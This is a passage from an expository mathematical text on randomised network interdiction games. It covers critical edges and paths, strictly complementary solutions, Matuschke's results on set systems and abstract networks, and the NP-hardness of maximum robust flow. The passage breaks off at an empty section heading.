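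Dahan and Amin found that their results also hold with unequal path costs if some minimum cut meets two conditions at each of its edges: the paths that the cheapest maximum flow uses through the edge all have the same cost, and no other path through the edge is cheaper. The interdictor can then remove each edge of the cut with probability 1 − α/p1, where α is the cost of the paths the flow uses through that edge. In their example, three separate streams of goods cost 2, 3 and 4 per tonne. With p1 = 10, the interdictor would remove the corresponding edges with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

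### Why a shared bottleneck breaks the pattern

In the running example, the direct path s–1–t, which costs 2, and the detour, which costs 3, both begin with the bottleneck edge s→1. Removing s→1 with probability 0.7 eliminates the profit on the detour, but eliminating the profit on the direct path requires a probability of 0.8. The interdictor could raise the probability on s→1 by 0.1, at an average cost of 0.3, but it is cheaper to remove 1→t with probability 0.1, at an average cost of 0.1.

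The edge 1→t lies in no minimum cut. The two minimum cuts, each of capacity 12, contain s→1, s→4, and either s→3 or 3→t. Replacing s→1 with edges further along would mean cutting both 1→t and an edge of the detour, which have a combined capacity of 10, compared with 6 for s→1. Measuring edges by their removal costs, or by the limits of the circulation problem, doesn't put 1→t in a minimum cut either, because s→1 then counts for 3, while 1→t and an edge of the detour together count for 7.

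The edge s→4, by contrast, lies in both minimum cuts, but the interdictor never removes it because removing it would cost 5 and stop only 1 tonne. A minimum cut can therefore include an edge that the interdictor never attacks and omit one that it does. If the detour cost 2 instead of 3, the interdictor would remove s→1 with probability 0.8 and never remove 1→t.

No cut of any size could represent this plan. A cut divides the nodes into a source side and a destination side and consists of the edges that cross from the first to the second. Node 1 would have to be on the destination side for the cut to contain s→1 and on the source side for it to contain 1→t. Critical edges can lie one after another on the same path, as long as the interdictor doesn't remove them at the same time.

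Dahan and Amin give a small example with three such edges in a row. In their network, the paths s–1–t and s–2–t each cost 5 per tonne, and the path s–1–2–t costs 3. The three edges of the cheap path each have a capacity of 1 and a removal cost of 1, and p1 and p2 are both 6. The break-even flow on each of the three edges is 1/6 of a tonne. In equilibrium, the router sends that amount on average along the cheap path and nothing along the other two. The interdictor removes s→1, 1→2 or 2→t with probability 1/6 each, and otherwise removes nothing.

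Without an interdictor, the network could carry its maximum flow of 2 tonnes along the two costly paths, leaving 1→2 empty. A maximum flow fills every edge of a minimum cut, so 1→2 can't belong to one. The edges s→1 and 2→t form a minimum cut, but an interdictor who removed both would waste a removal, since the cheap path uses both edges.

### Why one optimal solution can mislead

To find the critical edges without cuts, one could solve the dual and list the edges with a positive ρ. If the dual has several optimal solutions, this list may be incomplete. In the network with three edges in a row, each of these plans is optimal:

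| Plan | ρ on s→1 | ρ on 1→2 | ρ on 2→t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Ends only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mostly ends | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/5 |

All three plans block the cheap path with probability 1/2 and cost 1/2 on average. But someone who saw just the "ends only" plan would conclude that edge 1→2 is not critical.

The "equal" plan reveals all the critical edges but is misleading about the paths. No equilibrium flow uses s–1–t or s–2–t, but the plan blocks each with probability 1/6, just enough to make them break even, so they look as though the router might use them. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, any equilibrium flow must be a best response to all three plans. Each tonne the router moved from the cheap path to the costly ones would lower its profit against the other two plans, which block the costly paths more often.

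The "mostly ends" plan gives the right answer for both edges and paths. Together with the router's flow, it satisfies strict complementary slackness, which has three requirements:

- On every edge, either ρ is positive or the flow is below d/p2.
- On every edge, either μ is positive or the flow is below c.
- On every path, either the flow is positive or the prices ρ and μ add up to more than 1 − b_λ/p1.

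Under ordinary complementary slackness, the two statements in a line can't both be true, but they can both be false. In the "ends only" plan, for example, 1→2 carries exactly its break-even flow but has a ρ of zero. In a strictly complementary pair of solutions, exactly one statement in each line is true.

The Goldman–Tucker theorem guarantees that every linear program with an optimal solution has such a pair. This is because dual variables measure how the optimal value responds to small changes in the limits. If every optimal dual solution gives an edge a ρ of zero, lowering that edge's break-even limit very slightly leaves the optimal value unchanged, so some optimal flow stays below the original limit. The same argument applies to capacity limits.

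Suppose no optimal flow uses a certain path. Raising that path's profit very slightly leaves the optimal value unchanged, so some optimal prices must cover the higher profit. Along the path, these prices add up to more than its original profit.

So for each edge and each path, some optimal flow or some optimal list of prices makes one of the two statements true. The average of all these flows is still optimal, and so is the average of all these lists of prices. An average of nonnegative numbers is positive if at least one of them is positive, and an average of flows that respect a limit is below the limit if at least one of them is below it. The two averages therefore form a strictly complementary pair.

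### One pair identifies every critical path and edge

Dahan and colleagues prove that a single strictly complementary pair is enough to identify the critical paths and edges. The critical paths are those that carry positive flow in the pair's flow solution, and the critical edges are those with positive ρ in its dual solution.

One direction is immediate. The pair's flow and dual solution are optimal, so they give an equilibrium that includes every path with positive flow and every edge with positive ρ.

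Conversely, suppose the interdictor removes an edge with positive probability in some equilibrium. By the theorem of the previous section, this probability is the edge's ρ in some optimal dual solution, which may not be the one in the pair. Ordinary complementary slackness holds between any optimal flow and any optimal dual solution, so the pair's flow puts exactly d/p2 on the edge. Because the pair is strictly complementary, the edge's ρ in the pair's dual solution is also positive.

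The argument for paths is similar. If the router uses a path in some equilibrium, its average flow in that equilibrium is optimal and positive on the path. By ordinary complementary slackness, the pair's dual variables on the path add up to exactly 1 − b_λ/p1. Since the pair is strictly complementary, its own flow on the path must then be positive.

The pair also gives an equilibrium that includes every critical path and edge. In the running example, the flow and the dual solution are both unique, so they must be strictly complementary. All four paths are critical, and so are the edges s→1, 1→t and s→3.

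### Finding the pair

Dahan and colleagues point to several published methods for computing a strictly complementary pair. The simplex method may not find one, because it stops at a corner of the set of optimal solutions, and a corner is strictly complementary only if there are no other optimal solutions. Standard interior-point methods approach the optimal set through the middle of the feasible region and end up at a point away from the set's boundary. At such a point, every price that can be positive in an optimal solution is positive.

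One can also test a single edge by lowering its removal cost slightly and solving the router's problem again. The edge is critical if every reduction, however small, lowers the optimal value.

The six-edge network with a hub shows how much one solution can miss. With the costs used in the previous section, every edge carries half a tonne in equilibrium, which is exactly its break-even flow. The plan that guarded both sides of the hub equally still gave a→m and m→b a probability of zero. These edges are critical as well, because the interdictor can remove a→m instead of s→a, or m→b instead of b→t, at the same cost. A strictly complementary solution spreads the probabilities over all six edges:

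| Edge | ρ |
|---|---|
| s→m | 0.4 |
| s→a | 0.15 |
| a→m | 0.15 |
| m→t | 0.4 |
| m→b | 0.15 |
| b→t | 0.15 |

The same happens with paths. The router can produce this edge flow with just two paths, s–m–t and s–a–m–b–t, or with the other two. A strictly complementary flow uses all four, for example with a quarter of a tonne on each.

Listing the critical paths in a large network may be impossible. If the router can use both the direct road and the detour at every stage of the twenty-stage chain, all of the chain's million or so paths are critical. Dahan and colleagues write that a strictly complementary pair can be computed efficiently, but they can't mean that the computation writes out the flow on every path.

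The potentials offer a shorter description. For an edge i→j, define the reduced cost as

b/p1 + ρ + μ − (y_j − y_i).

The constraints on the potentials keep it from being negative. Along a path λ, the reduced costs add up to

b_λ/p1 + Σ (ρ + μ) − 1,

which is the amount by which the prices on the path exceed what it requires. This is zero only if every edge on the path has a reduced cost of zero. So with a strictly complementary dual solution, the critical paths are exactly the paths from s to t made up of edges with zero reduced cost. To describe all the critical paths in the chain, it is enough to mark which of its 60 edges have a reduced cost of zero.

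In the network with three edges in a row, the reduced costs under the "mostly ends" plan add up to 0 on the cheap path and to 5/6 + 1/5 − 1 = 1/30 on each of the two costly paths, so neither costly path is critical.

### Critical edges are not always the most damaging to lose

To check whether losing a critical edge would badly hurt the router, the next table compares each edge's probability of removal in the running example with the damage to the router if that edge vanished permanently and the router knew it. The third column gives the damage when there is no interdictor and the router starts with a profit of 94. The fourth gives the damage when both players adjust to a new equilibrium, starting from the router's payoff of 8.

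| Missing edge | ρ before the loss | Router's loss without an interdictor | Router's loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→1 | 0.7 | 46 | 0 |
| 1→t | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1→2 or 2→t | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| s→3 | 0.8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3→t | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| s→4 or 4→t | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The interdictor removes s→3 more often than s→1, although losing s→1 would do more damage. Losing 3→t would do as much damage as losing s→3, but 3→t isn't critical because it costs 5 to remove instead of 2. In equilibrium, all of the router's profit comes from the safe path, so the only edges whose loss lowers its payoff are the two on that path, neither of which is critical.

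Finding the most damaging edges is a different problem, and a harder one if several edges can be removed at once. In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013), Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin note that Wood proved that choosing a given number of edges to reduce the maximum flow the most is strongly NP-complete.

Which edges are critical also depends on what the goods are worth to each player. These are the results for the running example with the same network and costs but different values of p1 and p2:

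| p1 | p2 | Critical edges | Critical paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | s→1, 1→t, s→3 | all four |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1→t, s→3 | all except the detour |
| 10 | 6 | s→1, 1→t, s→3, s→4, 4→t | all four |
| 10 | 0.2 | none | all four |

When p1 is 2.5, the router no longer uses the detour, so the interdictor only has to guard the direct path. It does so at 1→t, which is cheaper to remove than s→1. The edge s→1 stops being critical, although it still belongs to every minimum cut. When p2 is 6, even the single tonne on s–4–t is worth attacking. The path's two edges each cost 5 to remove, so the interdictor can attack either one. When p2 is 0.2, no edge is worth the cost of removing it.

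In the same way, the prices of transport and removal can change which paths and edges are critical. In the network with three edges in a row, 1→2 is critical when p1 is between 3 and 7. Above 7, the router can guarantee itself a higher payoff by sending goods along the two costly paths, each of which uses only one of the edges s→1 and 2→t. This leaves the cheap path empty, so the interdictor has no reason to remove 1→2. If those two paths were cheaper, the router would switch to them at a lower p1.

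## Does the result hold beyond acyclic networks?

The networks so far have had no cycles, so goods that leave a node can never return to it. Most road networks do have cycles, because every two-way street is one. The main results still hold for networks with cycles, and also for many systems that aren't networks.

### What goes wrong on a ring road

Suppose a one-way ring road runs a→b→c→d→a. Goods can enter it from s at a or c and leave for t at b or d. There are two short routes, s–a–b–t and s–c–d–t, and two long ones, s–a–b–c–d–t and s–c–d–a–b–t.

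The proof by Dahan and colleagues puts one edge before another if some path crosses them in that order. The first long route crosses a→b before c→d, and the second crosses them in the opposite order. Each edge comes before the other, so the relation is not a partial order, and the algorithm can't rely on it to choose minimal edges.

The conservation law fails too. Suppose every edge costs 1 per tonne, p1 is 10 and there are no capacity prices. The long routes then have a required probability of 0.5 each, and the short ones 0.7. If the two long routes swap endings at a→b, the new routes are s–a–b–t and s–c–d–a–b–c–d–t. The second goes all the way round the ring and crosses c→d twice. Removing the loop leaves s–c–d–t. The two required probabilities add up to 1 before the swap and 1.4 once the loop is removed. The difference of 0.4 is the cost of the loop's four edges divided by p1.

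The interval method avoids both problems because it uses only shortest distances from s, which Dijkstra's algorithm can find with or without cycles. Suppose p2 is 1, every capacity is 10, and removing an edge costs 2 for a→b and c→d but 10 for the others. The optimal ρ is 0.7 on each of the two cheap edges. Both edges start at distance 0.1 from s, so they get the same interval, from 0.1 to 0.8, and the interdictor always removes them together. This blocks all four routes with probability 0.7, which is more than the long routes require.

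### Cuts in a general system

Matuschke replaces the network with a set system, which is a finite set of elements and a list of some of its subsets. Each listed subset serves as a path. The router sends flow along these paths, and removing any element of a path stops the flow on it. A cut is a set of elements that includes at least one from every path.

A system has the weak max-flow/min-cut property if the largest flow equals the smallest capacity of a cut, whatever the capacities. A fractional cut gives each element a nonnegative number so that the numbers on every path add up to at least 1. An ordinary cut is a fractional cut that uses only 0 and 1. The fractional cuts form a region with flat sides, and the system has the property exactly when every corner of this region is an ordinary cut. The capacity of a fractional cut is the sum of the elements' capacities, each multiplied by the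 element's number. By strong duality, the smallest capacity of a fractional cut always equals the largest flow, and at least one corner has this capacity.

This property is called "weak" because a stronger one also guarantees a maximum flow in whole units when all capacities are whole numbers. The router's goods are divisible, so the weak property is enough here.

As before, the sum condition is that the edge probabilities on each path add up to at least that path's required probability. Matuschke proves that this condition guarantees that a plan exists for all affine requirements if and only if the system has the weak max-flow/min-cut property.

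### Two random sets

The proof of the "if" half uses each element's gap g, which is b/p1 + μ in the game. The required probability of a path is 1 minus the sum of its elements' gaps, so the sum condition means that the values of ρ + g on each path add up to at least 1, and hence that they form a fractional cut.

Any fractional cut is a weighted average of corners, possibly plus some surplus. If the system has the property, these corners are ordinary cuts, and the interdictor can draw one at random using the weights as probabilities. This cut is the first random set, T1. It hits every path, but it contains too many elements, because an element with no surplus appears in it with probability ρ + g instead of ρ.

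The second set, T2, thins out the first, as in the earlier construction. It contains the elements whose ratio ρ/(ρ + g) is above an independent random number between 0 and 1. The interdictor removes the elements in both sets, so it removes each element with probability ρ.

In the running example, T1 is one of three cuts:

| Cut | Probability | Edges with a positive ρ |
|---|---|---|
| s→1, s→3, s→4 | 0.8 | s→1, s→3 |
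| 1→t, 1→2, s→3, s→4 | 0.1 | 1→t, s→3 |
| 1→t, 2→t, 3→t, 4→t | 0.1 | 1→t |

The ratios for T2 are 7/8 for s→1, 1/2 for 1→t and 8/9 for s→3. The interdictor removes s→1 and s→3 together with probability 0.7. It chooses each of three other options with probability 0.05: removing 1→t and s→3 together, removing only s→3, and removing only 1→t. It removes nothing with probability 0.15.

Since T1 hits every path, the interdictor can miss a path only if T1 contains an element of the path that T2 leaves out. For a single element, this happens with probability (ρ + g) − ρ = g. The interdictor therefore misses the path with probability at most the sum of the path's gaps, which is what the requirement allows. On s–1–t, for example, the interdictor drops s→1 from the cut with probability 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 and 1→t with probability 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, so it misses the path at most 20% of the time.

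If an element has a surplus, it appears in T1 less often, and the interdictor may remove it with a probability below ρ. Extra random removals raise that probability to ρ, and they can't unblock a path.

To prove the "only if" half, we take any corner of the region of fractional cuts, use its coordinates as ρ, and set every gap to zero, so that every path has a required probability of 1. The sum condition holds, so by assumption there is a plan. Every set in this plan must hit every path, which makes it a cut, and the corner is a weighted average of these cuts. But a corner can't be an average of other points in the region, so it must be an ordinary cut.

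The construction is efficient if a fast algorithm can find a minimum-weight path for any nonnegative weights on the elements. T1 then needs at most |E| + 1 different cuts, and the finished plan, before any extra removals, has at most |E|(|E| + 1) sets.

### Three workshops

The smallest system without the property has three elements, and every pair of them is a path. If each element has capacity 1, the largest flow is 1.5, with half a unit on each pair. A cut needs at least two elements, because any two it left out would form a path, so the smallest cut has capacity 2.

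Let ρ be 1/2 for each element, and let every pair have a required probability of 1. Each pair then satisfies the sum condition with equality. But the interdictor would have to remove at least two elements every time to meet these requirements, and with these probabilities it removes only 1.5 on average.

The same thing can happen when using a path has a cost. Suppose a firm can make each unit of a product using any two of three workshops. Each workshop can handle 2 units and charges 0.5 per unit, and a finished unit is worth 10 to the firm. A saboteur can close a workshop at a cost of 1 and gains 1 for each unit lost. Under the circulation problem's formulas, the firm would make half a unit with each pair of workshops, and the saboteur would close each workshop with probability 0.45. At least one workshop in each pair would have to be closed 90% of the time. Since two closure probabilities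 add up to exactly 0.9, the saboteur could never close two workshops at once. The three probabilities could then total at most 1, but they total 1.35.

This game still has an equilibrium, but a different one. The firm makes one unit with each pair of workshops. The saboteur closes one workshop at random 30% of the time and two at random 70% of the time. Each unit is lost with probability 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the firm breaks even. The saboteur gains 1 either way, since closing one workshop stops 2 units and closing two stops all 3. Unlike the interdictor in an acyclic network with transport costs, the saboteur makes a profit, and each workshop handles twice its break-even flow.

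### Abstract networks and other systems

The sum condition works for a large class of systems called abstract networks, which Hoffman introduced in 1974 to show how generally Ford and Fulkerson's proof of the max-flow min-cut theorem applies. In an abstract network, each path has its own order of elements. If paths P and Q share an element e, there must also be a path whose elements all come from P up to e or from Q from e onward. This path can skip some of those elements, so it can leave out a loop, as s–c–d–t did on the ring road. It can also put them in a different order.

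The three workshops can't form an abstract network. Each workshop would have to come first in both of its pairs or last in both, which is impossible with three workshops in a triangle.

Matuschke extends the interval method to abstract networks. An element's interval starts at the smallest total length of the elements before it on any path that contains it. This can be hard to compute, because even in an ordinary network with cycles, finding a path through a given edge that never repeats a node is NP-hard. If the network is given explicitly, one can add an edge from each node to t with a gap of 1, so that every route from s to a node extends to a complete path. For other abstract networks, Matuschke's algorithm computes starting points only for the elements that the plan needs. It must check on the order of |E|³ times whether a given set of elements contains a path.

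Other systems with the weak max-flow/min-cut property include:

- **Arborescences:** sets of edges that form a tree leading from a fixed root to every other node.
- **T-joins:** sets of edges in an undirected network that meet each node in a chosen set T an odd number of times and every other node an even number of times.
- **Directed cuts:** all the edges that leave a group of nodes which no edge enters.

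Arborescences give a natural version of the game. Suppose a company sends software updates from its headquarters r to offices A and B, and an update is useful only if both offices receive it. The links are r→A, r→B, A→B and B→A. The company can send data directly to both offices, or to one office that forwards it to the other, so there are three arborescences. Each link can carry 2 gigabytes and costs 1 per gigabyte, and a gigabyte that reaches both offices is worth 10. An attacker gains 1 for each gigabyte that doesn't. Cutting a link costs 1 if it leads into A and 2 if it leads into B.

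Every tree uses two links, so the attacker must spoil it with probability 0.8 to take away the profit. Every tree enters A exactly once, so the attacker cuts r→A and B→A with probability 0.8 each and doesn't cut the links into B. It doesn't have to coordinate the two cuts because no tree contains both links. The company sends 2 gigabytes on average, one over each link into A.

### When the sum condition is not enough

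Matuschke proves that even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete in general, and that it remains so when every required probability is 1 and no path has more than three elements.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an interdiction problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list has at least one true entry and one false entry. Each clause has three entries, such as "x, not y, z". In the interdiction problem, each variable and its negation become two elements, each with ρ = 1/2, that together form a path. Each clause also becomes a path, as does the clause with all its entries negated.

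The interdictor must always block the path formed by x and "not x", and the probabilities of removing them add up to 1, so it always removes exactly one of the two. Each removed set therefore assigns a value to every variable. The set also contains an entry from each clause and from its negation, so each clause has at least one true entry and at least one false entry, and the assignment solves the puzzle. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, the interdictor can remove either all the true entries or all the false ones, with probability 1/2 each.

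Even so, the 63% guarantee for separate decisions holds in any system whose probabilities satisfy the sum condition. The chance of missing a path is the product of 1 − ρ along it. For a given sum of ρ, this product is largest when all the values are equal, and never more than e^(−π). The path is therefore blocked with probability at least 1 − e^(−π), which is at least (1 − 1/e) × π.

For the three elements with ρ = 1/2, independent removals block each pair 3/4 of the time. The best plan removes one random element half the time and two the other half, which blocks each pair 5/6 of the time. Matuschke leaves open whether better guarantees exist for particular classes of systems.

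### Requirements that are not affine

The equivalence theorem covers only affine requirements. As described earlier, these are the only requirements the conservation law allows in acyclic networks, and in other partially ordered sets if their links can also carry amounts. In networks with cycles, the two conditions need not be equivalent, as in the ring road example.

Matuschke's 2023 paper on requirements beyond the affine case replaces the conservation law with an inequality. When two paths swap endings, the total of their requirements must not fall. On the ring road, the total rose from 1 to 1.4. The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its proof uses the version given here. The sum condition is sufficient for all abstract networks whose requirements satisfy this inequality.

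The proof uses the more flexible version of the minimal-element algorithm, which can miss a path that another path dominates. In each round, it also lowers every path's requirement by the same amount, whether or not the new set blocks that path. This preserves the inequality, so the next round can work the same way. The original algorithm lowers only the requirements of the paths it blocks, which can break the inequality when there are cycles.

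Matuschke also identifies balanced hypergraphs as the systems in which the sum condition is sufficient for any requirements. These hypergraphs contain no odd cycle like the one formed by the three workshops. Such a cycle is a ring of an odd number of elements in which each neighbouring pair lies on a path that contains no other element of the ring. Even an acyclic network can contain one. In the earlier example with six checkpoints, checkpoints 1, 4 and 5 form such a ring, because routes 1–3–5, 1–4–6 and 2–4–5 each contain exactly two of them. The sum condition is therefore sufficient for that network only if its requirements are restricted, for example by the conservation law.

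A system that fails in the affine case can also work under different requirements. In one of Matuschke's applications, a utility inspects power lines often enough to deter sabotage. Suppose a power station G supplies towns A and B by the lines G–A, G–B and A–B. A saboteur gains 3 by cutting off A and 5 by cutting off B, but incurs a penalty of 10 if an inspector is on any of the lines attacked.

| Towns cut off | Lines attacked | Required chance of inspection |
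|---|---|---|
| A | G–A, A–B | 0.3 |
| B | G–B, A–B | 0.5 |
| both | G–A, G–B | 0.8 |

Every pair of lines is a possible attack, just as every pair of workshops was a path. If all three requirements were 1, inspecting each line half the time would satisfy the sum condition, but no plan with those inspection rates could meet the requirements. The requirements can't all be that high here, because an attack on both towns earns the sum of what the separate attacks earn.

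The general theorem covers systems in which any two paths have a join and a meet. For two attacks, the join cuts off every town that either attack cuts off, and the meet cuts off only the towns that both cut off. The requirements of the join and the meet must add up to at least as much as those of the two attacks. In the example, the join of the first two attacks is the third, and their meet cuts off nothing, so the condition holds because 0.8 + 0 ≥ 0.3 + 0.5. If all three attacks had a requirement of 1, the condition would fail because 1 + 0 < 1 + 1.

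Three further conditions hold for every power network of this kind. A larger attack never has a lower requirement. No line appears more often in the join and meet together than in the two original attacks. If a line belongs to both a smaller and a larger attack, it also belongs to every attack between them. Matuschke proves that, under these conditions, the sum condition is sufficient and a plan can be computed efficiently.

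Suppose that inspecting G–A costs more than inspecting the other two lines together. The cheapest solution is then to leave G–A alone and inspect A–B with probability 0.3 and G–B with probability 0.8. These add up to 1.1, so the utility must sometimes inspect both lines at once. It can do so because the attack on those two lines requires only 0.5, which leaves a slack of 0.6. The algorithm first assigns probability 0.3 to inspecting both lines, which is all that A–B requires. It then assigns the remaining 0.5 for G–B to inspecting that line alone. The utility inspects nothing the other 20% of the time.

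## Why does a fixed limit on removals make the game hard?

So far, only cost has limited the interdictor. Suppose instead that removals are free but the interdictor can remove at most k edges, like a security agency with k teams of inspectors. Transport is free too, so the router wants to maximize the flow that arrives and the interdictor wants to minimize it. This game is much harder to solve than the one with costs, even though it is zero-sum from the start and has fewer parameters.

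Suppose goods travel from s to a junction m, either on a highway with a capacity of 6 tonnes or on one of six lanes with a capacity of 1 tonne each. They then cross one of three bridges from m to t, each of which can carry all 12 tonnes. The interdictor can remove two of these ten edges.

### Two problems with the same answer

In the maximum robust flow problem, the router commits to a path flow, and the interdictor, who sees it, removes the k edges whose loss stops the most flow. The router tries to maximize the amount that still arrives, called the flow's robust value. In the example, the router can send 12 tonnes and divide the goods from each road equally among the bridges. The interdictor's best reply is to remove either two bridges or the highway and one bridge. Either pair stops 8 tonnes, so the robust value is 4.

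In randomised network interdiction, the interdictor first commits to an interdiction plan that never removes more than k edges. The router knows the plan's probabilities but not which edges will be removed, and sends the flow that delivers the most on average. In the example, the interdictor can remove the highway every time, along with one bridge chosen at random. Nothing arrives by the highway, and each of the 6 tonnes on the lanes has a 2/3 chance of arriving, so the router can't average more than 4 tonnes.

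The two answers agree in every network. Write S for the total flow sent and L for the largest loss that k removals can cause. The router's problem is to

maximise S − L, subject to

flow on each edge ≤ c,

interdicted flow ≤ L for every set of k edges,

with no negative amounts on any path. In the dual, each edge has a capacity price μ and each set of k edges has a probability. The problem is to

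minimise Σ μc, subject to

Σ μ over the edges of λ + (chance that the plan blocks λ) ≥ 1, for every path λ.

Against any fixed interdiction plan, the most the router can deliver on average is the lowest possible Σ μc. Solving the dual therefore gives the interdictor's best plan, and by strong duality the dual's optimal value equals the router's. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin proved this equality in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*. An interdictor who commits to a random plan does as well as one who sees the flow before choosing.

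### How much randomising helps

In the example, an interdictor who had to announce two specific edges would choose the highway and a lane, and 5 tonnes would arrive. Randomising the choice lowers this to 4 tonnes.

The gain from randomising can be much larger. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin proved that it can cut deliveries by a factor of at most k + 1, and they found networks that come arbitrarily close to this bound. In one of them, K lanes of capacity 1 lead to a junction, and k + 1 bridges of unlimited capacity lead out of it. A predictable interdictor can do no better than remove k lanes, because a single remaining bridge could carry everything, so K − k tonnes arrive. An interdictor who randomises removes all but one of the bridges, and the router has to guess which one is left, so K/(k + 1) tonnes arrive on average. With 100 lanes and four removals, that is 20 tonnes instead of 96.

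They also study a router that reserves an amount on each edge in advance but can redirect goods within those amounts after the removals. If the interdictor uses its best random plan against each kind of router, redirecting can multiply deliveries by at most k. Their example for k = 2 has K lanes and two bridges, plus a second highway system that carries K tonnes to the same junction and K tonnes straight to the destination. With K = 100, if the interdictor removes the highway and a random bridge, a router that can't redirect loses half the goods on the lanes, so 50 tonnes arrive. A router that can redirect has reserved room for 100 tonnes on each bridge. After the same removals, the remaining bridge can carry everything from the lanes because no highway goods are using it. The interdictor's best plan against this router is to remove the highway and one lane, so 99 tonnes arrive.

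### Edge flows no longer suffice

In the six-edge network with a hub, removing the same two edges stopped one tonne or two, depending on how the router split its edge flow into paths. The split doesn't affect the robust value there, because an interdictor with two removals can stop everything by removing both edges out of s. It does affect the robust value in some other networks. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (Mies, Peis and Wierz, 2017) gives a network where the same edge flow has a robust value of 1 with one split and 0 with another. In the highway example, suppose the router still sends 4 tonnes over each bridge but puts the highway's goods only on the first two bridges. The third bridge then carries 4 tonnes from the lanes, so removing it together with the highway stops 10 tonnes instead of 8, and the robust value falls from 4 to 2.

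In the priced game, the router could split an optimal edge flow into paths in any way, because no equilibrium plan cut a used path twice. An interdictor with a fixed number of removals may have to cut some used paths twice, as it does when it removes the highway and a random bridge. The second cut is wasted. The router wants to choose paths that make this waste as large as possible, but an edge flow doesn't show how much of the goods on one edge also use another.

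The router's problem therefore needs a variable for each path. On the twenty-stage chain with k = 2, it has more than a million variables. Apart from the requirement that no amount be negative, it has only 1,830 constraints, 60 for the edges and 1,770 for the pairs of edges.

### From one removal to two

With a single removal, the split is irrelevant again, since the loss is the flow on the missing edge. The router can maximise S − L with a limit of min(c, L) on each edge, which takes one unknown per edge and one for L. Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair (2001), in *Maximizing residual flow under an arc destruction*, gave a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of steps depends on the size of the network but not on the capacities. They also showed that some maximum flow is always optimal. In the highway example, the router can send anything from 9 to 12 tonnes and still be sure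 that 6 arrive, because each extra tonne on the highway raises the possible loss by one tonne.

In 2007, Du and Chandrasekaran argued that the problem becomes NP-hard at k = 2. For a fixed k, the dual has a manageable number of variables but a constraint for every path. The usual approach is to solve the problem with a few constraints, search for another that the solution violates, add it and repeat. They proved that this search is NP-hard. By a classic theorem, the search can be done quickly exactly when every linear objective can be optimised quickly under the same constraints, so they concluded that the dual was hard too.

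Disser and Matuschke (2017) found the gap in the 2007 proof in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*. The theorem implies that some objectives are hard, but the dual here always has the objective Σ μc, which gives no weight to the probabilities of the sets and might still be easy. In fact, the networks in the 2007 proof all had a cut of two edges, so the interdictor could stop all the flow and the answer was always zero. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin had relied on the flawed proof for their own hardness theorem.

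Disser and Matuschke then proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard if k can grow with the network. Their proof relies on the worst k edges being hard to find even when the flow is known. It doesn't apply when k is fixed, because one can then try every set of k edges. A network with 60 edges has only 1,770 pairs of edges, but about 10^17 sets of 30.

Some cases are easy for any k. If every edge has capacity 1, any maximum flow is a maximum robust flow. When the interdictor removes k edges of a minimum cut, no flow can deliver more than the total capacity of the cut's remaining edges. A maximum flow still delivers at least this much after any k removals, because each removal stops at most 1 unit.

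The problem is harder when goods come in whole units. Disser and Matuschke proved that, with k = 2 and capacities of at most 3, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best robust value is 2 or 3. If no capacity exceeds 2, the problem is easy for every k.

The question about divisible goods stayed open until November 2025, when Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, proved three results:

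- **Fixed k:** for every fixed k above 1, maximum robust flow is NP-hard, and so is finding the best random plan.
- **Any k:** if k can grow with the network, both problems are at least as hard as every problem in P^NP[log]. This class contains the problems that one can solve quickly with a small number of calls to a solver for NP problems, where "small" means logarithmic in the size of the input.
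- **Whole units:** if k can grow and goods come in whole units, maximum robust flow is Σ2P-hard. Typical problems in the class Σ2P ask whether one side has a choice that works against every reply from the other.

Planners often solve NP-hard problems with software for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. The second result implies that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no mixed-integer program of reasonable size can describe this game in general.

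### How a timetable becomes a flow

Matuschke's proof for k = 2 starts from the fractional colouring problem. Suppose a school has to schedule one-hour exams, and exams that share a student can't take place at the same time. The school can interrupt an exam and finish it later. If five exams form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours, the school can give each of the five non-conflicting pairs half an hour and finish in 2.5 hours. Without interruptions, it would need 3. Deciding whether the school can finish within a given number of hours ℓ is NP-complete.

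Matuschke turns this into a flow problem by building a chain with one stage for each pair of conflicting exams. Each stage has ℓ parallel edges of capacity 1, and the router must send ℓ tonnes, so it fills every edge. In the stage for exams v and w, one edge is labelled v and another w.

Suppose for now that the interdictor can remove two edges only if they have the same label, and that the router must not lose more than 1 tonne. Each edge labelled v carries one tonne, so the loss from removing two of them stays at 1 tonne only if the same goods cross both. Every path the router uses must therefore contain all the edges labelled v or none of them. No path can contain both labelled edges of a stage, so the labels on a path belong to exams that don't conflict. If each tonne stands for an hour, the flow is a timetable that takes ℓ hours. Conversely, any such timetable gives a flow that meets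 the router's target.

Three exams that all conflict with each other need 3 hours, and the network shows why 2 tonnes can't work. In the first stage, the goods for exams 1 and 2 each take one of the two edges. In the stage for exams 2 and 3, the goods for exam 2 take their own edge, so the goods for exam 1 have to take the edge labelled 3. But exams 1 and 3 need different edges in the last stage.

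The real interdictor can remove any two edges, so Matuschke has to make pairs with different labels unattractive. The full construction raises the capacity of each original edge to a large number M and adds M − 1 tonnes of background goods to it. If two edges have different labels, at least one tonne of background goods has to cross both, so removing them stops at most 2M − 1 tonnes. If the labels match, no background goods cross both edges, so removing them stops 2M − 2 tonnes of background goods plus whatever the router loses of the original goods. The router now aims to lose at most 2M − 1 tonnes, which again allows a loss of only 1 original tonne. The background goods have their own sources and destinations, and a final set of extra edges makes the router keep to them even though all goods now travel from one source to one destination.

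### Why randomising makes the problem harder

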